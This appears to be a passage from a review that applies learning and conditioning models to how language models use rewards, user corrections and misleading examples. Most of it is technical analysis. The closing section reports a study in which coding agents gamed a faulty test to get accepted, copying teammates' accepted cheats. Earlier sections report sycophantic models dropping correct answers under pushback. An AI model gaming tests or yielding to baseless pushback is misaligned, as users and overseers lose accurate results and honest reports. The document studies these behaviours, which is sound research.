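A model could also be optimistic about rewards because it is optimistic in general. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether 16 models gave higher probabilities to good outcomes than to bad ones. Fourteen did, but Anthropic's frontier models tended to give higher probabilities to bad outcomes. The models were making forecasts rather than learning from rewards, but the results are a reason not to assume that newer Claude models share Claude 1.3's optimism.

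### When the best-fitting model cannot reproduce the choices

An equation can fit behaviour better than its alternatives and still describe it poorly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who decides on each of 150 days whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent decides whether to inspect. They compared a delta rule with two rules that also predict the opponent's behaviour, and with a fixed strategy.

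With an ordinary prompt, the delta rule fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best. Sohail and colleagues then used the fitted rule to simulate players of the game. DeepSeek had worked on 1.4% of days, but its simulated counterpart worked on 66%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 4.8% and 59%. The simulated players gradually learned that working brought higher rewards.

The fit looked good because the rule was given the models' real earlier choices to predict each new one. Centaur's success at predicting a simulated learner was misleading for a similar reason. A fitted learning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also check that the rule can reproduce the behaviour by itself.

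GPT-5's choices, by contrast, best fit a rule that accounts for how a player's own moves will influence the opponent. A simulated player following this rule worked on 32% of days, compared with 34% for GPT-5, but switched less often. A newer model may therefore respond to rewards by reasoning about what causes them, which a learning rate for a single option would not describe.

### Improving from scores

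Rewards can also help a model improve at a harder task. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when the prompt contains the model's earlier attempts and their scores. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and every new prompt contained all its earlier attempts. GPT-4.1 also scored the attempts by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

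The model eventually solved 90% of the problems. It solved 49% when it made each attempt without a record of earlier ones, even though a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Performance fell when the researchers changed all the scores to 0.

In another test, models wrote abstracts for papers published after their training data ended. The overlap with the real abstract kept growing over 200 attempts, although the models' only feedback was a score. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can perform reinforcement learning within a prompt.

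Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the scores in more ways. Qwen-3.5-9B improved at coding tasks and simulated science experiments as its earlier attempts accumulated. It improved about as much when the scores were random or missing. On the coding tasks, it improved only slightly less when the scores were inverted so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best.

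They also tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, on 360 combinations of model and coding problem, with the same five attempts in every version of the prompt. True scores produced better results than no attempts, random scores and inverted scores in only 14 cases. In 133 others, the attempts helped, but true scores were no better than false ones. Even if scores had no effect, true scores should come first by luck in about a third of the 147 cases where attempts helped, so 14 is surprisingly low. Many results were probably ties, which Kwon and colleagues counted as showing no effect of reward.

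Their clearest evidence comes from measuring how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied an earlier attempt. Each prompt contained ten attempts at the same problem.

| Prompt | Worst attempt copied | Best attempt copied |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| This attempt's score inverted | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

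The model copied attempts more when their scores were higher. But it produced the worst attempt more than three times as often when the prompt included it with its low score as when the prompt left it out. This fits a contiguity rule better than learning from rewards, under which a failure should make the model less likely to try the same thing again. Neither giving every attempt a score of 0 nor telling the model to try something different reduced copying much.

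Kwon and colleagues describe the effect of reward as small, about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt. That figure comes from the probability of the worst attempt. Showing the best attempt raised copying by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the scores raised it by another 1.2. The model may therefore learn more from high scores than the 14% figure suggests.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles do. GPT-4.1 is probably more capable than most of the models in the later study, and it received a score for each step. Those scores could show where an attempt went wrong, whereas a program's overall test score does not show which line to change. Kwon and colleagues also note that they did not test models with more than 100 billion weights. Testing a current frontier model on the Game of 24 with their inverted scores would help settle the disagreement.

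### Prediction errors inside the model

When each option has its own value, we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it uses a delta rule or a weighted average, but its internal states might show which. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B. The main task had two steps. The first choice earned nothing but led to one of two places, where the second choice earned a reward.

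In such a task, a learner needs to credit the first choice for the later reward. The temporal-difference error does this:

δ = r + γV_next − V

Here V is the value of the choice just made, V_next is the value of the best choice available next, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, the error is r − V, as in the slot-machine task. A learner that used the full error fit Llama's choices better than one with γ set to 0.

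The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down a model's internal state into a small number of active features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like those of the fitted learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

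In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a program that was learning to cross a grid. Llama was less accurate when the prompt contained random rewards instead of the real ones, so it must have used the rewards. Switching off four error-like features also reduced its accuracy.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a fitted learning rate, because they test the effect of changing something inside the model. But a correlation of 0.58 has other possible explanations. The feature could represent surprise in general, for example, and similar features appeared when Llama read sequences without rewards.

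The tasks also never combined two predictors of the same reward. An experimenter could test for a summed error by adapting the overexpectation experiment, presenting two signals that each predict a reward of 1 together with a single reward of 1. A feature that represents the summed error should indicate a negative error, because the signals together predict 2, while a feature that compares the reward with each signal's prediction separately should indicate no error.

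In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found related signals while models solved mathematics problems. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a model's internal state were enough to predict whether it would reach the correct answer. Another small group tracked sudden changes in the model's chance of success, such as when the model made a mistake. Setting 1% of the numbers in one early layer to zero lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect.

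Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected numbers may simply be unusually large. The signals concern the model's progress on a problem, and the prompts contained no rewards. A model could have these signals without using a score in its prompt.

### Predictions for praise, penalties and credit

The fitted rules lead to three practical predictions, which have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

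| Prediction | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties teach less than praise | Yes, in several tasks | Supported for Claude 1.3; newer models vary |
| This difference disappears if someone else made the choice | Yes, for Claude 1.3 and small trained networks | Supported, but repetition could explain it |
| A feature gets little credit if another already predicted the reward | No | Unknown |

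Penalties seem least effective when the prompt does not show a better alternative. The models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* rarely switched after a loss, and low scores did little to stop Qwen-3.5-9B from copying failed programs. Someone who wants a model to avoid its past failures might do better to leave the failed attempts out of the prompt. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the share of answers that matched a failed attempt fell from about 30% to 12%.

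Schubert's prompts varied who made the choices, but they also varied the choices themselves, because the other player tried both machines equally often while the model picked its own. A stricter test of framing would be easy to run. An experimenter could take one record of choices and results and change only "you played" to "someone else played". If the model responds more to losses under the second wording, the framing itself matters. That would be useful for agents that read logs of their own work, because a developer could present the log as another agent's.

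The third prediction is blocking. In the earlier example, a user approves answers that quote a source, and later those answers also happen to be short. If each approved answer scores 1 and the model learns at Claude 1.3's rates of 0.87 and 0.10, a single early reward for quoting a source would be enough to block learning about brevity. After eight more rewards for answers with both features, brevity would have a strength of 0.08, compared with 0.58 if the first reward had gone to an unrelated feature. The blocking index would therefore be 0.87.

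To test this, the prompt could end by asking the model to choose between a short and a long answer, neither of which quotes a source. The control prompt would replace the early quotation with an unrelated feature, such as a friendly greeting. A learner that keeps a separate average score for each feature would prefer the short answer equally often in both prompts.

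## How models respond to user corrections

A user's correction usually supplies a better answer, whereas a score in a prompt only rates the answer given. Suppose a user asks how long a parcel will take, a model answers three days, and the user later writes that it took five. In conditioning terms, the cues are the features of the request, such as a label on the parcel. The prediction is the model's answer and its confidence, and the outcome is the delivery time in the user's reply. The prediction error is two days. A delta rule would raise the estimate for the next parcel with that label by a fraction of that error, and would leave the estimate unchanged if the user had replied "Yes, three days".

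The comparison between shocks and user corrections fails for two reasons. First, a correction is a user's report of an event rather than the event itself, and users make mistakes. How much a model should change its answer depends on the user's reliability, which varies with the subject. A user who corrects a model about the day they want to travel is almost certainly right, but one who corrects it about the population of Peru may not be. Second, training makes models agreeable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm them, so training on those ratings can reward agreement with false beliefs. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

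### A user who is right 70% of the time

Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of two possible answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time says it is the other one. Either the model is right and the user wrong, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or the model is wrong and the user right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. (This assumes that the user and the model make their mistakes independently.)

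In a delta rule, assuming the correction is true means setting the outcome for the model's original answer to 0. At a learning rate of 0.3, confidence in that answer falls by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, from 90% to 63%. The table shows both calculations for other starting levels of confidence.

| Confidence before | After, Bayes' rule | Change | After, delta rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
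| 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.17 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.69 | −0.30 |

The delta rule lowers a model's confidence most when that confidence was highest, whereas Bayes' rule then barely lowers it. The difference is clearest in log-odds, where Bayes' rule subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, at any initial confidence. The delta rule subtracts 0.7 at a confidence of 0.60, 1.7 at 0.90 and 3.8 at 0.99. An experimenter can give the same correction on many questions and plot the shift in log-odds against initial confidence. A flat line supports Bayes' rule, and a rising line supports the delta rule. Varying the user's stated reliability provides a second test, because corrections from a user who is right half the time should not change a Bayesian learner's confidence.

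Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two rules. Both lower a confidence of 0.60 to below 0.5 but keep a confidence of 0.90 above it, so both predict that a model abandons uncertain answers more often than confident ones.

The result also depends on how the experimenter measures confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* points out that a supporting reply can't raise a prior already reported as 100%. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures in the same conversations. As the user kept asking again, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell, while the likelihood of its answer often rose. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Token probabilities are the better measure for these experiments, provided the experimenter first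 checks them against the model's accuracy.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

The experiment closest to this example is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave Gemma another language model's answer and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make its answer agree or disagree with Gemma's. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's own first answer from it.

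A Bayesian learner should change its answer only if its confidence in that answer is below the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed its answer even when its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule: switch below | Gemma: switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

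Advice that is right half the time contains no information about a two-way choice, yet it changed most answers when the model's confidence was below 0.77. In our example, where the adviser is right 70% of the time and the model is 90% confident, Gemma would usually have switched answers.

Neither Bayes' rule nor a delta rule describes Gemma's response to advice well. Gemma's average change in confidence was 2.58 times the change that Bayes' rule predicts after contradicting advice, and 1.10 times after supporting advice. The changes also did not follow the curve that Bayes' rule predicts across levels of confidence. In our example, a delta rule with a rate of 0.3 gives a similar ratio after a contradiction (2.55) but too low a ratio after support (0.55), although both ratios vary with confidence and accuracy.

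In an ordinary conversation, the model's first answer stays in the prompt, and seeing that answer made Gemma less likely to change it. After receiving advice that contradicted its answer, Gemma changed it in 85% of cases when the answer was hidden but in only 39% when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. None of the learning rules compared earlier predicts this effect, though it resembles the tendency to repeat choices in the slot-machine tasks.

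Newer models are also sensitive to a source's reliability. Shapira and colleagues took questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. The user's claim was about as persuasive when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user does not seem to explain much of the effect.

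Some sycophancy looks like ordinary learning from testimony with too much weight on the user, so a model can seem less sycophantic because it is harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and suggestions from sources described as trustworthy 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. When Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two smaller models, the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

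A model may recognise which source is more reliable and still ignore this when choosing between them. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two sources that disagreed and how often each had been right, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap never changed its choice. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and changed its choice after every swap. An experimenter who finds that a model violates Bayes' rule should therefore check whether it is using the stated reliability at all.

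### Pushback without a reason

Many user corrections contain no evidence. Tran recounts the early work on how models respond to them. Perez and colleagues found that models repeat users' stated views, Sharma and colleagues traced this partly to human ratings, and Laban and colleagues found that just asking "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy.

Later experiments also count how many wrong answers models correct after pushback. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long their reply could be. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on a broad knowledge test.

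| Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The overall effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were right at first. Qwen3-4B started at 66%. With long replies, it gained 14.7 points from wrong answers that became right (0.34 × 43.2) and lost 9.0 points from right answers that became wrong (0.66 × 13.6). A model with the same two rates would lose accuracy overall if it started above 76%.

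A learning rate does not explain why reply length matters so much, since the initial confidence and the correction were the same in both cases. In a longer reply, the model can work through the question again, and the correction prompts it to do so. But the model still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% confident in, which is hard to justify when the user gave no reason.

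Pushback did more harm in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). A Qwen model abandoned 42% of its right answers and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model abandoned 43% and corrected 14%. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report a similar imbalance when six simulated peers agree. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned from 16% to 63%, while unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 33% to 52%. But the comparison is uneven because three of the six peers already gave the correct answer in the baseline, and no wrong answer had more than one supporter. Unanimity was therefore a bigger change from the baseline when the peers were wrong.

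Whether the user supplies an answer also makes a large difference. Evidence against one of two options supports the other, but rejecting an answer to an open question does not show what should replace it. Tran tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Further requests corrected two of them and starting a new conversation corrected none, whereas stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. Pushback corrected far fewer answers in Tran's study than in Lee's, possibly because Tran's users asked for brief replies to open questions, while Lee's study used long replies to multiple-choice questions.

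*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that models differ in which of these two kinds of pushback changes their answers more. The study used moral questions and compared each reply with a control that left out the user's objection. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, a model's rank on one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to its rank on the other, so no single learning rate for "corrections" could describe both. The effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were mixed than on those where they always agreed. This difference is compatible with both Bayes' rule and the delta rule, as the earlier calculation showed.

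### Corrections that do not last

A model may accept a correction and later use the old information again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* with 414 tasks in areas such as arithmetic and programming. A user described each task over several messages. In some conversations, the user changed a detail, for example from four bags to two. In others, the user suggested the same change and then decided against it.

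Eight models scored an average of 55% in uninterrupted conversations, 50% after the user accepted a change and 47% after the user rejected one. The outdated detail appeared in 31% of the new errors after an accepted change, and the rejected suggestion appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejected one. A contiguity rule would predict something like this, because mentioning a detail links it to the task whether or not the user adopts it.

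The evidence that corrections fade is weaker. Accuracy fell by another 3.5 points when four rounds of clarification followed an accepted change. But four rounds of clarification without a prior change lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, so the 3.5-point drop may be unrelated to the correction.

Restating a mistake to correct it can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, included a failed command and its error message in the prompts of six models with at most 1.7 billion weights. The average probability of repeating the failed command, out of four possible commands, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect remained when the message didn't indicate whether the command had worked, so the main cause was the presence of the command's text. Telling the models not to repeat the command did not help, but replacing it with a description of the failure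 removed 76% of the effect. Kwon and colleagues saw the same kind of copying in a larger model.

Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later errors in the same task. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of errors of a different type. But some types of error may be easier to fix than others, which would produce the same pattern.

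A correction has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), four models acknowledged the harm in their answers every time a user criticised those answers, but they gave harmful answers just as often in new conversations. This is not recovery in the conditioning sense, because the models had no record of the corrections.

Agents that keep notes between conversations can retain a false claim after it is retracted. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Two rounds of editing lowered the rate of later failures from 35% to 30% in one system and from 37% to 31% in another, although about three quarters of the false claims remained in the notes.

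### Four conditioning tests for corrections

None of these studies included two features that could each explain the same correction. The parcel example can be adapted to do this. Some parcels carry an invented label, such as "velt" or "orin", and the user corrects each of their estimates from three days to five. Parcels without a label take three days, as estimated. The user never gives a reason, because saying "the velt label caused the delay" would tell the model which feature explains the correction.

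If the model made the estimates itself, it might start getting them right partway through. The corrections would then stop at different points in the blocking and control prompts. The record should instead list the estimates of an older program that always estimates three days, and the model should take over only at the test. This also avoids the model's bias towards its own visible answers.

The table shows how many days a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would add to the usual three. The rate for orin is 0.1 in the overshadowing test, where the other label is much more noticeable.

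| Design | Record | Test | Days added | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | velt corrected 8 times, then velt and orin together 8 times | orin | 0.06 | 1.0 if another label replaces velt in the first phase |
| Overshadowing | A vivid label and orin together, corrected 8 times | orin | 0.5 | 1.1 if the vivid label is new each time |
| Extinction | velt corrected 8 times, then 4 velt estimates with no reply | velt | 0.5 if silence counts as no delay | 1.9 if silence counts as no information |
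| Recovery | velt corrected 8 times, then a long exchange on another topic | velt | 1.9 | 1.9 if the other topic comes first |

**Blocking.** If the velt label already explains the delays, the model should learn almost nothing about orin. If so, a user whose complaints all seem to have one cause would have to name the second cause. As before, the experimenter should also run the two phases in reverse order.

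Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, study how an assistant can work out which of its earlier interpretations were wrong when a user rejects its proposal. Suppose it has made two interpretations, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the user rejects the proposal only if at least one of them is. The rejection raises the probability for each to 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If the user then says that the first was wrong, the probability for the second falls back to 10%. Their method extends this reasoning to many interpretations and decides which ones to check or discard. It needed 46–79% fewer additional turns to recover from a failure than the best alternative they tested. This shows that it is useful to work out how likely each interpretation is to be wrong, but a separate program does the calculation, so the result is not evidence that language models show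 blocking by themselves.

**Overshadowing.** If models show overshadowing, they should attribute the delay mostly to the vivid label. When a user rejects a report because of a small error in its units, the model might change the unusual title instead. The existing evidence is indirect. In Gumaan's experiment, the text of a command outweighed the message that it had failed. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the order of the text changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while the sources' track records changed them by less than one point. Both results show that a superficial feature can dominate, but neither involves two cues that predict the same outcome.

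**Extinction.** A correction that is not repeated should fade only if the model treats the user's silence as evidence against it. Silence after an estimate of three days could mean that the parcel arrived on time or that the user did not bother to reply. The experimenter can compare a prompt in which the user is silent about the last four velt parcels with one in which those parcels have no label. If the response to velt falls equally in both, the cause is the extra text, as it may have been in the conversations that Chen and colleagues tested. A third version, in which the user confirms that the last four velt parcels took three days, would show how the model responds to unambiguous extinction.

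**Recovery.** Here the first learning is the mistaken estimate of three days, and the later learning is the correction. In animals, later learning depends more on the setting than first learning does, so by analogy the old estimate should return when the topic changes. The delta rule predicts no return, because the unlabelled parcels keep the original topic from gaining much strength as a cue. Chen and colleagues' results give some support to the animal-based prediction, since outdated details came back after the user had replaced them, but their tasks did not change topic. Like the bell in the extinction test, a reminder such as "remember my corrections" just before the test would show whether the model still had access to the corrections.

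## Misleading and adversarial demonstrations

A prompt can show a model the same mistake many times, whereas a user corrects it one answer at a time. Suppose a company wants a model to mark customer messages as "urgent" or "routine", but the two labels are swapped in every example in its prompt. Researchers call the examples in a prompt demonstrations. These ones mislead the model in the same way whether the swap was accidental or deliberate.

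### Two shapes of curve

Suppose the model labels messages correctly at first, so its expectation of a swapped label is 0. Under the delta rule, the first swapped example has the largest effect at any learning rate, because the error is largest then. A Bayesian learner might instead weigh two hypotheses, that the labels in this prompt are normal or that they are swapped. Say it first gives the swapped hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is −6.9 in log-odds, and each swapped example raises the log-odds by 0.5.

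| Swapped examples | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.3 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian learner | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The Bayesian learner's log-odds rise steadily with each swapped example, but its probability hardly changes over the first eight and then rises quickly. Someone who tested it with only four would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that twenty would also be harmless.

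### A formula for the switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured such curves in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts contained up to 128 answers to a yes-or-no personality questionnaire, all typical of one personality, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. "Yes" was the typical answer to half of the statements, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new statement as that personality would. They also steered the model by adding a vector for that personality to its internal state.

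They describe the log-odds of the matching answer as

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the starting log-odds, with no examples and no steering.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of one unit of it.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they provide.
- α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, as in the table above. If α is 0.5, the sixteenth example adds only about an eighth as much as the first.

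The switch falls where the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With made-up values of −6 for b, 1.5 for γ, 0.5 for α and 2 for a, an unsteered model switches at 16 examples. One unit of steering towards the personality lowers that number to about 7, and one unit away from it raises the number to about 28. Each unit changes the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on how close the model is to switching. One unit towards the personality raises the probability from 1% to 8% after one example, and from 50% to 88% after sixteen.

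To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The correlation between the predictions and the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personalities, and the correlation for the switch points was 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results, although the switch-point correlation was only 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B switched after just a few examples.

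This test is easier than it sounds, because the formula had already been fitted to the whole range of example counts at neighbouring steering strengths, so it did not have to predict a late switch from a few early examples. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, which may hide large differences between prompts. It covers only two competing beliefs, and it fails under very strong steering, where the model's answers drift towards 50%.

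Steering and examples may also be less interchangeable than the formula implies. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Steering could produce the same estimate as a written record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion weights, however, sixteen further tosses erased the effect of steering, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In the formula, later examples cannot remove what steering has added.

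An S-shaped curve does not prove that a model is Bayesian, either, because a delta rule can produce a similar one. Suppose the delta rule has a learning rate of 0.05 and feeds the choice rule from the slot-machine tasks, with β at 14 and the value of the correct answer fixed at 0.5. The probability of the wrong answer is then 9% after eight examples and 54% after fourteen, compared with 5% and 52% for the Bayesian learner above. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three other curves on seven language models, and most of the differences in fit were not significant. Given the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted later results best, but only in small networks trained on artificial data.

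In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that large models could learn to follow swapped labels from examples, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. Bigelow and colleagues included a similar task, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" were swapped. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples for this task than for the personalities, and the formula again fitted well (0.96).

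### Do good examples placed first protect a model?

Blocking protects only against learning about a new cue, so it does not apply to the company's prompt, where the messages are familiar and the labels change. The first swapped label there produces a large prediction error. Blocking could help if correctly labelled urgent messages all began to mention a discount, because a model that already expected those messages to be urgent would learn little about discounts.

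Under the delta rule, placing correct examples first does not protect against the swapped examples that follow. A model that already labels messages correctly makes no errors on the correct examples, so it learns nothing from them. The table gives the expectation of a swapped label after 20 swapped examples, with and without 8 correct ones first.

| Rule | 20 swapped | 8 correct, then 20 swapped | 20 swapped, then 8 correct |
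|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Plain average of examples | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Bayesian learner | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For the Bayesian learner, each correct example cancels one swapped example, regardless of their order. An average that gives more weight to recent examples behaves like the delta rule.

Nobody appears to have run exactly this comparison, but the coin experiments by Li and colleagues come close. They measured how many new tosses would carry the same weight as an earlier record of 64 tosses. Suppose 75% of the 64 tosses were heads, followed by 16 tosses with only 25% heads. A learner that weights every toss equally estimates 65% heads, while one that counts the old record as 20 tosses estimates 53%. Nine open models counted the record as between 20 and 53 tosses. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would count it as less than a tenth of one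 toss, and only a rate of about 0.03 or lower would give a count within the observed range. So earlier evidence does make these models less easily swayed by new tosses, but by less than the amount of evidence would justify.

The form of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. When the prompt gave only the totals for the 64 tosses, the models treated them as worth anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they treated the evidence in both forms as worth 58 to 67 tosses, close to the correct 64.

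Reasoning had a similar effect in *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026). Seven models read one letter per message and then decided which of two letters had appeared more often. They relied mostly on the last few letters when they answered directly, but weighted every position nearly equally when they reasoned in writing. Without reasoning, then, a few misleading examples just before the question could outweigh many good ones earlier. Telling the models whether their answers were right did not fix this. Over ten games, their direct answers became less accurate and more confident, and they relied even more on recent letters.

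Good examples can also be mixed with bad ones. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B word sequences that followed paths through a hidden grid, mixed with sequences that followed a hidden ring. The larger the share of ring steps in the text, the later the model switched to predicting grid steps. The ring steps may have delayed the switch by acting as competing evidence, but a text with more ring steps also contains fewer grid steps, which would delay the switch anyway.

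Models differ in how strongly they respond to any evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence multiplied the odds of the right conclusion by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning but by only 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. A model that responds less strongly might resist misleading examples better, but it would also learn less from good ones.

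### Copying the nearest example

A single misleading example can matter because it closely resembles the question. The made-up-word test in *From Copying to Composition* measures this with prompts in which the most similar example points to a different answer than the definitions do. Of 17 open models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the answer that followed the rule, and three showed no clear preference.

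Model size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B assigned 80% of the two answers' combined probability to the copied answer, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B assigned it 9%. Five of the six models that copied belonged to the older Pythia family.

The researchers then blocked the models from attending to particular words when they answered. Blocking the misleading ending raised Pythia-2.8B's log-odds for the correct answer from −2.1 to +2.6. Blocking the word that specified which form to produce lowered Qwen3-8B's from +8.9 to −1.5. Deleting the most similar example from the prompt helped the smaller Pythia-1.4B a lot but barely affected Qwen3-8B. Removing a misleading example is therefore most useful for a model that tends to copy.

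Discouraging a 360-million-parameter model from copying the misleading ending did not teach it the rule. When further training penalised attention to that ending, the attention fell almost to zero in the targeted parts of the network, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Models learned to write the correct form when definitions followed by questions about them made up 3% of their further training text.

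In these prompts, one example conflicted with a rule, so the results don't show how many misleading examples it would take before the eight models that followed the rule stopped doing so.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study misleading examples from other agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

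Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Further experiments varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats | 0 | 1 | 3 |
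|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is so far above 7% largely because one sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, even though they had not seen any cheating.

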